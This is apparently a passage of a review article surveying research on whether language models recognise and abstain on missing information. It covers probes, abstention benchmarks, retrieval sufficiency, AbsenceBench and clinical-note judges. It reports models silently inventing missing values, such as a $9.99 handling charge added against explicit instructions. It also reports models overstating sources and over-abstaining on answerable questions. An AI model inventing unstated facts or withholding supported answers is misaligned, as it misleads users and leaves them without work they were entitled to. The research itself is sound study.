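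Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain, using the contribution of each part of the circuit instead of the total. On held-out questions, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.4% and AUROC from 0.782 to 0.864. The same kind of network reached only 69.4% accuracy with randomly chosen parts, so the choice of parts mattered.

Most of the improvement came from reducing over-abstention, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so these figures imply that the new policy would still have tried to answer about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from about 30%.

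### Specific answers about unfamiliar people

A model that lacks a fact can also give a vaguer answer. Someone who doesn't know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the state of Victoria might still know he was born in Australia. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tests whether models do this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know.

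The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They had another model invent names that resembled real ones, such as Australian-sounding names to replace Peiper's, and counted how often a sample of the real and invented names appeared in the Pile. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, while the median invented name appeared no more than twice.

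In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe on the hidden state at the end of a name separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.9. A second probe, just before the answer, could predict whether the answer would be specific or general. Even so, the models overwhelmingly gave specific answers about invented people and companies.

Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probability of wrong specific answers with that of correct general ones. The larger models favoured the wrong specific answers, while the smallest favoured the general ones, so the errors didn't come only from a model starting a wrong answer and being unable to take it back. Adding more background about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers, even though the background didn't contain the answer.

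Pythia models are trained only to predict text, so nobody has taught them to abstain or to prefer a safe answer. In ordinary writing, a place name usually follows "was born in". Some of the study's general alternatives to a place name were also awkward, such as "his birthplace", an unlikely ending for that sentence about anybody. The study is good evidence that prediction training can produce a signal of unfamiliarity without connecting it to caution. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, whose later training may make that connection.

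### What the probes detect

These findings could mean that models represent their gaps but fail to act on them, or that they represent something simpler that often accompanies a gap, such as an unfamiliar name or a certain style of question. Similar doubts apply to signals in reasoning models that a problem is unsolvable and to probes for missing images.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports a version of the second reading. It argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, an answer built from familiar but irrelevant facts could produce internal states much like those behind a correct answer. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper would be an example, since the model could recall plenty about both.

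One useful control for a probe is a classifier with no access to the model being probed. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave questions to a language model with only 22.7 million parameters, too small to know many facts. They trained a classifier on the small model's hidden states to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions, so much of a probe's apparent success could come from the question alone.

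For example, Llama might be good at geography and bad at music, or do better on yes/no questions because guessing works half the time. On a set of short factual questions called ParaRel, the question-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70, but the probe's lead roughly doubled.

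That lead is evidence of information specific to Llama. The probe's lead held up less well on questions that needed longer answers, where the same control cut it from 0.15 to 0.07. Subtracting one AUROC from another also separates the two kinds of information only roughly, and Seo and colleagues call their measure approximate. Still, question style alone doesn't easily explain the remaining lead on ParaRel.

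They also criticise SelfAware, a popular test of whether models know their limits. It labels questions like "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, whatever that model has learned, so a classifier can do well by recognising that kind of question.

KUQ may have the same problem, because questions about the future and unsolved mysteries tend to sound different from ordinary trivia. The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the Commit-Abstain Circuit raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on KUQ, but by only 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue, so more than half of its average gain came from the test where question style is most likely to help. MuSiQue gives better evidence that models detect gaps, because removing a document doesn't change the wording of the question. The margin had its highest average AUROC on MuSiQue.

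Another control is to train a probe on one kind of gap and test it on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2's hidden states to detect when a passage lacked the answer to a question. The probes reached about 90% accuracy on similar questions and worked well on equations with an undefined variable. But they did badly when the model had to judge whether it knew the age of a famous person, such as the actor Gerard Butler, or an unfamiliar one, such as Tania Scott. Individual sparse autoencoder features were just as inconsistent.

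We would expect this if models have separate signals for gaps in the input and gaps in the training data, since detecting a missing sentence is quite different from detecting an unfamiliar person. However, Heindrich and colleagues found that their search had missed good features for some of the other tests, so a more general signal might exist too. Nguyen and colleagues' network transferred to two new tests, with an average gain of 6.9 percentage points, but one was SelfAware and the other, like MuSiQue, required combining several documents.

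Borderline cases are another difficulty. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states for questions a model could and couldn't answer overlapped heavily near the boundary. Part of the overlap could come from bad labels, since a lucky guess can make the model seem to know an answer. Ferrando and colleagues avoided most borderline cases by leaving out names for which the model got only one fact right. Their features may therefore separate known from unknown less clearly on half-known names, where a reliable signal would be most useful.

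An and colleagues trained models to answer or reply "I don't know" using only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary. On the trivia test TriviaQA, this raised Llama 3 8B's combined score for answering and abstaining to 77.1 out of 100. Prompting alone scored 48.8, and a standard method that trained on right and wrong answers without a probe scored 74.4. Training can make a model abstain more appropriately, but most of the improvement over prompting didn't require a probe.

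There is fairly strong evidence that models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, because intervening on that signal changes what they do. The evidence that models represent the absence of a particular fact is weaker. Researchers could test this better by asking about the same well-known person in the same style each time and varying only whether the model had learned the fact. They could do so by training two copies of a model on biographies that were identical except for one detail. If a probe still worked on people and facts it wasn't trained on, neither familiarity nor wording could easily explain its success.

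Most of these studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku used only a small number of prompts. Larger models may have better signals, since the AUROC of the margin generally rose with size within each family that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Later training may also make models better at using those signals to decide when to abstain. That might be why Gemini 4 Argon guesses so rarely on obscure facts, but outside researchers can't examine its hidden states to find out.

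## Questions and source documents that lack a needed fact

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models maths problems that lacked a needed fact. One problem was to calculate how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance from a television advertisement, but it omitted the shipping and handling charge. One model wrote that the charge was $9.99, added it to three payments of $29.98, and gave a final answer of 6. Had it made up a charge five dollars lower, the saving would have been five dollars higher. Its instructions were to use only the information provided, make no extra assumptions, and reply "I don't know" if something was missing.

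The problem comes from SUM, a test made up mostly of competition problems altered so that they can't be solved, for instance by deleting a key quantity. Many of the originals are public, so a model that supplies the missing number might be partly recalling it from training rather than inventing it. Either way, the number isn't in the problem, and the user gets no warning of that.

Models can also run out of tokens before they either abstain or invent an answer. Another problem asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) but never defines the operation ⊗. In one response, a model kept returning to the missing definition until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens. On SUM's 284 unanswerable test problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, abstained on 17%, invented an answer to 28% and ran out of tokens on the other 55%. Counting every failure to abstain as an invented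 answer would therefore raise the apparent rate of invented answers from 28% to 83%.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. It describes five main kinds of unanswerable question: those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, have an answer that may have changed since training, depend on personal opinion, or lack a necessary detail. The analysis splits the last kind in two, according to whether the detail is missing from the background or from the user's request. For example, an owner says her dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

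To make unanswerable maths and science questions, the researchers chose problems that give some background before the question, then made a copy of each with everything before the question deleted. A problem about a baker's sales might become just "How much money did she make?" They also kept the originals, so they could check that a model was able to answer when it had the background.

Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Caveats and partial answers could count as abstentions, as well as outright refusals. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked whether models abstained too often, and found that their abstentions were usually correct.

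Abstention scores ranged from almost perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. On average, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion version. Better accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models tended to abstain more on maths problems with the background deleted, but less on questions about events after their training.

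### What reasoning training changes

The benchmark's best-known result is that training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, pairing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. Each pair has the same architecture and original training data, so the difference should come mainly from the reasoning training. The reasoning models could think for up to 4,000 tokens before they had to start a final answer, and the judge evaluated only that answer.

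Two pairs are a small sample, but other results in the paper support the same conclusion. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For questions with missing background, it had already dropped sharply when the model was trained on example responses, perhaps because few of the examples lacked important information. Giving s1.1 a larger thinking budget made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths test and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

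The likely cause is the incentive to guess described by Kalai and colleagues, because this kind of training usually rewards only correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, c points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a confidence threshold of c.

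Simply using this reward often failed. In a small maze test with c at 0.3 or more, models soon learned to take the safe exit every time, and then almost never tried the maze, so training had little to push them back. Arora and colleagues fixed this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training can no longer easily settle on always abstaining. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on more than 70% of the problems.

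Those problems had answers, but they were too hard for the model. When a problem lacks a number it needs, a definite answer has almost no chance of being correct, so the same reward should favour abstaining even more clearly. But a model can learn this only if its training includes such problems, and even then it may not notice that the number is missing.

### Results for newer models

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models, including versions of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3.1. Even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. Commercial models show a similar effect. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models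 would question impossible or ambiguous instructions to a robot, and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) suggests that reasoning makes a model more likely to answer questions, whether or not they are answerable. Its unanswerable questions come from web pages dated after a cut-off, which the models can't consult. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 45% of these questions with thinking off and on only 7% with thinking on. But thinking also raised the share of *answerable* questions that the model attempted from 70% to 96%, and its accuracy from 24% to 39%. A user who mostly asks answerable questions might prefer to have thinking on.

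*DeclineCraft* counts replies that deny a question's premise separately from abstentions. Without search, these denials made up 32% of all responses to unanswerable questions, so a low abstention rate doesn't mean a model invented answers to the rest. Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 4% of these questions, but some of its other replies may have been denials like ChatGPT's "That didn't happen".

The strongest recent models vary a lot in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced each correct option with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions even when the correct option was present, and removing that option raised the rate by only 11 percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose by a similar amount. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained when the correct option was present.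 All eight models abstained somewhat more after it was removed, but the change was statistically convincing for only two.

Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct option, but most of that rate reflects general caution. The rate would have looked impressive if the researchers had tested only those questions. The test is harder than spotting a missing number, because it requires enough knowledge of Arctic science to recognize that every option is wrong.

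Models seem to handle obvious gaps better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 93.8% of prompts that referred to an absent attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. An unfilled placeholder marks the gap, like an empty cell in a table, whereas a maths problem missing its handling charge can read normally.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

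A model that invents a handling charge may not have noticed that the charge was missing, or it may have noticed and carried on. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility by interrupting models partway through their reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had never reached a conclusion, the model correctly replied "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. Models could also often explain why the question was unanswerable, but the researchers' prompt had already revealed that it was.

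The researchers also trained a probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For most models, the probe distinguished them with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. But by then the model may have already written that a number is missing, so the probe could be detecting that text rather than a separate internal signal.

Liu and colleagues then used the probe to prompt abstention, without changing the model's parameters:

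1. The probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable at the end of each segment of reasoning.
2. If that probability passes a threshold, the program inserts a warning that information may be missing. It tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything unstated.
3. The model can then finish early.

On SUM, this raised the abstention rate from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by one or two percentage points. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from a drop in runs that never finished, from 55% to 23%. Invented answers fell less, from 28% to 16%. When the researchers let this model stop early but left out the warning, invented answers rose to 33%, so cutting the reasoning short isn't enough if the model still tends to answer.

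Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured noticing and abstaining separately. Their detection rate is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model's written reasoning recognises that something is missing or ambiguous. Since abstentions almost always followed such a recognition, the overall rate splits into two factors:

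abstention rate = detection rate × share of detected gaps that lead to abstention

A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model pointed out the gap in 45.3% of its responses, but it abstained in only 41.1% of those (about 18.6% of all responses) and answered anyway in the rest. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the internal push towards abstention in other models comes late and is often insufficient.

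Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,091 example responses that judge whether the question is answerable, then solve the problem if it is and abstain if it isn't. They then used reinforcement learning to reward following this format, acting in line with the verdict, and the outcome. A correct answer or a justified abstention scored 1, an error scored 0, and abstaining on an answerable question scored -1. A small adjustment favoured shorter responses when the model should have abstained but didn't, and longer ones when it got an answerable question wrong.

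The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only the outcome reward, and with a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first.

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt only | 57% | 53% | 93% |
| DeepSeek 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 65% | 53% | 81% |
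| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 53% | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt only | 73% | 66% | 90% |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 69% | 64% | 92% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 99.3% |

The figures near 100% are less surprising than they look, because the format requires a model to abstain once it has written "unanswerable". For Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve didn't improve detection over the prompt. The model still missed 27% of the gaps, and teaching it to act on the gaps it detects can't help with the ones it misses.

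The method also made the models abstain on some questions they should have answered. On answerable questions, the share of correct responses fell from 92% to 87% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen. That trade-off might be worthwhile in medicine, but less so for homework. The prompt achieved much of the same benefit without training, and it reduced accuracy by about as much for Qwen and by rather less for DeepSeek.

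Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models typically identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. They trained four small models with a reward that discourages reasoning past that point, which improved abstention by an average of 14.7% and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Their 83 human participants, by comparison, spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The participants abstained more accurately than the reasoning models, but they first saw examples of both kinds of question and had to label each new one as answerable or not, so they were unlikely to forget that abstaining was an option.

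### Retrieved documents that fall short

Missing information is harder to spot in a long document than in a short maths problem. A search may return five pages that mention the right person and town but not the date the user asked for. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes wrong answers given when the retrieved text lacked the necessary information from those given when the model misused text that had it.

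Under one definition, a context is sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition doesn't require the supported answer to be true, so a system can apply it without being given the correct answer.

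People used this definition to label 115 pairs of questions and contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched their labels on 93% of the pairs, so the researchers used it to label three larger datasets. It labelled the context insufficient for 55% of the questions in one of these, Musique, even though the dataset's creators had supplied the passages.

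Retrieval made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the figures include questions that the retrieved text did answer. But when the text didn't contain enough information to answer, models still often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

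They also gave *correct* answers to between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or they combined one step from the text with another from training. Other questions, such as yes/no questions, gave them a good chance of guessing correctly. A system that blocked every answer with insufficient context would block these correct answers too.

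Joren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a language model's answer would be wrong, using a label for whether the context was sufficient and the model's own confidence estimate. For open models, they obtained that estimate by sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were right. This would cost too much for commercial models, so they asked those models for their most likely answers and the probability of each. The system abstained whenever the predicted risk passed a chosen threshold. A hospital could set a lower threshold than a quiz app because wrong answers could do more harm there.

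Using a sufficiency label together with the model's confidence to decide when to answer raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain varied by dataset, and for Gemma on Musique the label added nothing to confidence alone. Fine-tuning models on examples answered "I don't know" was less successful, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

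*DeclineCraft* has more encouraging results for newer models, at least on questions that the documents can't answer. GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 43% of these without retrieval and on 70% after a single search, but the rate fell to 53% when it could search repeatedly. Gemini 3 Flash's rates under the same three conditions were 4%, 71% and 67%. One search may show a model that the answer isn't there, while further searches give it more related material to build an answer from.

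### Questions that a document only partly covers

Real questions often have several parts, and a document may cover only some of them. In a small pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part separately. In one scenario, someone moving to the UK asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether it covers their family. One version of the reference material deals with the surcharge and the family but leaves out what the payment buys. The material doesn't state that healthcare is free for everyone, although that would be easy to assume.

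Mohammadi wrote six versions of the material for each of five scenarios and ran the resulting 30 cases five times each on claude-haiku-4-5, a small Anthropic model, and on llama3.1:8b. By default, Claude made an unsupported claim for 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. He then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, but Llama also began withholding answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

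With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors came from overstating the source. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5. A missing qualifier is easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence is in the document, but it can mislead an applicant whose programme requires 7.0 as much as an invented figure would.

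Overstatement is also hard to count. The original judge, claude-haiku-4-5, was also one of the models tested. It found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. When Mohammadi rescored the same responses with a stronger Claude model, these rates rose to 17% and 19%. Claims about *uncovered* parts still dropped sharply under the new judge, from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

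Mohammadi calls the study a pilot, and it is too small to give precise rates. The 95% interval for Claude's 71% runs from 55% to 86%. He also wrote all 30 cases and was the only person to check the judges by hand. The fall to nearly zero is far too large to be due to chance, but the cases may be too easy to show how a strong model handles subtler gaps once it has the instruction.

### When the document is wrong

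An instruction to stay within the source can't help much if the source contains a false answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the same questions with different sets of passages. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", one passage originally named Tami Lynn. In the misleading version, Setiawan changed the name to "Anne Archer" and put the passage among four others that didn't contain the answer.

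Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were told to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered no more than 1% of the questions. When a passage contained a false name planted as the answer, they answered 41.6%, usually with that name. Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient reduced that rate only to 37.8%.

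The passage naming Anne Archer is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a plausible answer. A model that gives her name has followed its instructions. This isn't gap-filling in the usual sense, since the evidence is present but false, though Setiawan counts it as a failure to abstain. A careful human reader with no other source would probably make the same mistake.

To catch a misleading passage, a model needs something to compare it with. Setiawan had the models answer each question again from memory and abstain if the two answers conflicted. The share of questions they answered fell to 13.3% with misleading passages, but it also fell from 79% to 33% with good ones, because the small models' unreliable memories often conflicted with correct passages. Larger models might do better, but Setiawan didn't test any. Comparing separate sources would avoid relying on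 memory, but it wouldn't catch an error they had all copied.

### When filling a gap is reasonable

Mohammadi's default results don't necessarily show that models are bad at recognising what a document leaves out. The default prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and gave it reference material, without telling it to use only that material. A human adviser with an incomplete leaflet would probably add what they knew. The scoring also counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true or the model had first said it wasn't sure. The 71% rate therefore includes some answers that a user might have welcomed and that wouldn't count as gap-filling, because the model admitted it was unsure.

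The user can't tell which sentences came from the source documents. Someone asking about visa rules may assume the whole answer reflects an official document, when part of it comes from training data that is two years out of date. The organisation running the service may also be responsible for the service's answers. That is a good reason to add Mohammadi's instruction to an immigration service, though not to every chatbot.

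It also matters whether general knowledge could supply the missing fact. Rules on whether students may work are public, and a model may well have learned them. But it could not have learned the weight of a particular dog or the notice period on a missing page of somebody's rental contract. For these, the model can only give a typical value, which might be useful as long as the user knows that it is one.

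A model can avoid inventing a value without refusing to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts responses to a missing premise into five types: silently making something up, stating an assumption, abstaining, giving a conditional answer, and asking for the missing information. It treats asking and conditional answers as better than a generic refusal. For the television advertisement, a model could reply that the saving is the shop price minus $89.94 minus the handling charge. For the dog, it could ask how much she weighs.

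Stating an assumption is less satisfactory, but much better than hiding it. If the model had written "Assuming a handling charge of $9.99", it would have reached the same answer of 6, and the user could have corrected the charge. Stating an assumption works less well when almost everything is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes models that invented drying times for a problem with no quantities in it, and no single assumption would have made that calculation valid.

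Most people who paste a rental contract into a chatbot won't think to tell it how to handle missing pages. They may want general information about notice periods as well as what their own contract says. If the contract's notice period is missing, a model could by default tell them so and give a typical figure, clearly labelled as typical.

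## Text removed from a document

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can identify what has been removed from a document by comparing it with the original. The benchmark gave each model the original and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, then asked it to list exactly what was missing.

The test has 4,302 examples, made from poems, sequences of numbers, and lists of changes to code. For the poems, the prompt asked the model to help a student who had recited a poem from memory and might have skipped some lines. In one copy, "And so, to you, who always were" runs straight into "In memory of early times". The correct answer is the line between them in the original, "To me, I give these weedy rhymes". The shortened version still sounds like verse, so a reader without the original might not notice that a line is missing.

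The score, called F1, penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrongly listed + missed)

If 20 lines are missing and a model lists 15, of which 12 are right, its F1 score is 24 ÷ (24 + 3 + 8), or about 69%. A model that repeated the whole original would list every missing line but also all the others, so it would score about 18%.

A simple program could solve every example, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems but only 31% on code, where no model scored above 40%. GPT-4.1 averaged 49%. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, scored 5% on poems and would have done better by repeating each poem in full.

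All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had the same four results at the top, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer models. Current models may well do much better, and one that can run code could use a file-comparison program.

### Inserted lines and marked gaps

Fu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse on three models. They added lines about Harry Potter to poems and code, at about the same rate as they had removed lines before, and asked the models to list the additions. Across both kinds of document, the models averaged an F1 of about 96% for inserted lines and 39% for missing ones.

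Another experiment marked each gap with either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The table shows F1 for unmarked missing lines, missing lines marked with those words, and inserted lines.

| Model | Poems: missing | Poems: marked | Poems: inserted | Code: missing | Code: marked | Code: inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | 99.5% | 35.7% | 64.9% | 97.1% |
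| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | 99.5% | 31.3% | 46.8% | 92.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | 99.5% | 29.0% | 46.8% | 86.2% |

The comparison with inserted lines probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find. The prompt told the models that the extra lines were related to Harry Potter, and such a line stands out in an old poem, so a model could often find it without looking at the original. Inserting lines by the same poet would have been a fairer test, because the model would have had to compare the two versions.

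Marking the gaps raised scores by an average of 35.7% in relative terms (about 16 percentage points) across both markers and all three kinds of document. On poems and code, the "missing line" marker eliminated a little over a third of the difference in scores between missing and inserted lines. So the models still made many mistakes when they could see where every gap was. They had to find the matching place in the original and copy the line exactly, which may be hard in a long document.

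Models tended to score higher when more lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that long gaps are easier because the model can keep reciting the original until it reaches a line that is still in the copy. But part of the effect could come from the scoring. A model that repeats the whole original would score about 18% when a tenth of the lines are missing and about 67% when half are, so listing too many lines lowers the score less when more are missing.

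### Queries, keys and gaps

Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, give the standard formula. A model has many attention heads, and each one works as follows:

1. At the current token, the head computes a *query*, a list of numbers that represents what to look for.
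2. It computes a *key* for that token and every earlier one, representing what the token has to offer, and scores how well each key matches the query.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It computes a *value* for each token, the information to pass on, and adds the values together in proportion to the weights.

The weight on a token is:

weight = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

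If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two split the rest.

A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no keys there for an attention query to match. Fu and colleagues' initial hypothesis is that this is why models struggle with gaps, and that a marker helps because it has keys of its own. They didn't examine the models' internal states. The marker result fits their hypothesis, but also the simpler explanation that finding a marker is easier than comparing two long documents.

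The deleted line still has keys in the original, which is part of the input. In the poem, "In memory of early times" follows a different line in each version. A model could in principle detect that mismatch when it reaches this line in the copy.

The number sequences are another reason for doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on them even without its reasoning mode, although a missing number has no key either. Many of the sequences go up or down in equal steps, so a missing number can be inferred from the numbers around it. For example, 121 is missing from the sequence 117, 125, 129, 133.

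Reasoning raised Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%. Reasoning models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that some were reconstructing the original. Writing out each line of the original would give a model a specific line to look for in the copy, so it could find gaps without any change to the attention mechanism. Reasoning was not enough by itself, though, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 30%.

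There is more direct evidence that attention can register an absence. Friedman and colleagues found features in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, that respond to a pattern unless a particular word is present. One is active at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it.

The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose the token scoring 2 is "://". If "twitter" also appears and scores 3, the weight on "://" falls from 79% to 25%, which weakens the feature. When the feature is strong, it therefore indicates that the text contains a web address but not "twitter". Friedman and colleagues found such rules in more than a quarter of features, even in the model's first layer.

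The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which familiarity with the subject suppresses, seem to work on a similar principle.

Attention can evidently represent the absence of something specific that the model has learned to look for, but this doesn't show that it can easily detect an arbitrary gap. GPT-2 learned during training that "twitter" matters in a web address, whereas a model looking for lines removed from a poem has to notice the absence of any one of several hundred lines that it may never have seen before.

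### Clinical notes with a missing fact

People who check documents often have no intact copy to compare them with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in notes drafted by AI scribes, which turn a recorded medical consultation into a note for the doctor to sign. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits of such notes.

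Companies can check notes automatically with a *judge*, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. A fact missing from the note is still in the transcript, unlike an answer that a source document never contained. But a good note leaves out much of the conversation, so the judge has to work out which facts belong in it.

To test judges, the researchers needed notes that definitely lacked a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians weren't reliable enough to serve as the complete versions. An audit of 98 of them found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in every case. Fox and colleagues therefore started from the transcripts, which came from simulated consultations with no real patients:

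1. A model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each.
2. Three separate checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivia or important omissions, and for information from outside the transcript.
3. The researchers used the list to repair an existing note, which gave them a clean version.
4. Two models graded how much each fact mattered.
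5. The researchers removed one fact from the clean note, and a panel of models checked that it was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Real notes often repeat the same fact, which made it hard to remove every trace of one. Fox and colleagues discarded 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Their main test has 293 pairs of notes in which one version lacks a fact, such as the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and 202 pairs in which one version has added or altered content. In some of the pairs with a missing fact, they deliberately left a trace of it elsewhere in the note.

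The researchers tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT-family model. They measured discrimination as the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean one, plus half the ties, so 0.5 is chance. Discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The judge that did best on omissions gave the incomplete note a lower score in 43% of pairs, the same score in 41%, and a higher score in 16%.

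Four of the eight judges were told only to check that the transcript supported everything in the note, so they unsurprisingly missed omissions. The other four were also told to look for missing information, but they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

In practice, a judge sees a single note, without a complete version to compare it with. The judge with the best discrimination flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another flagged 42% of the incomplete notes but also 32% of the complete ones.

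### Other reviewers, human and machine

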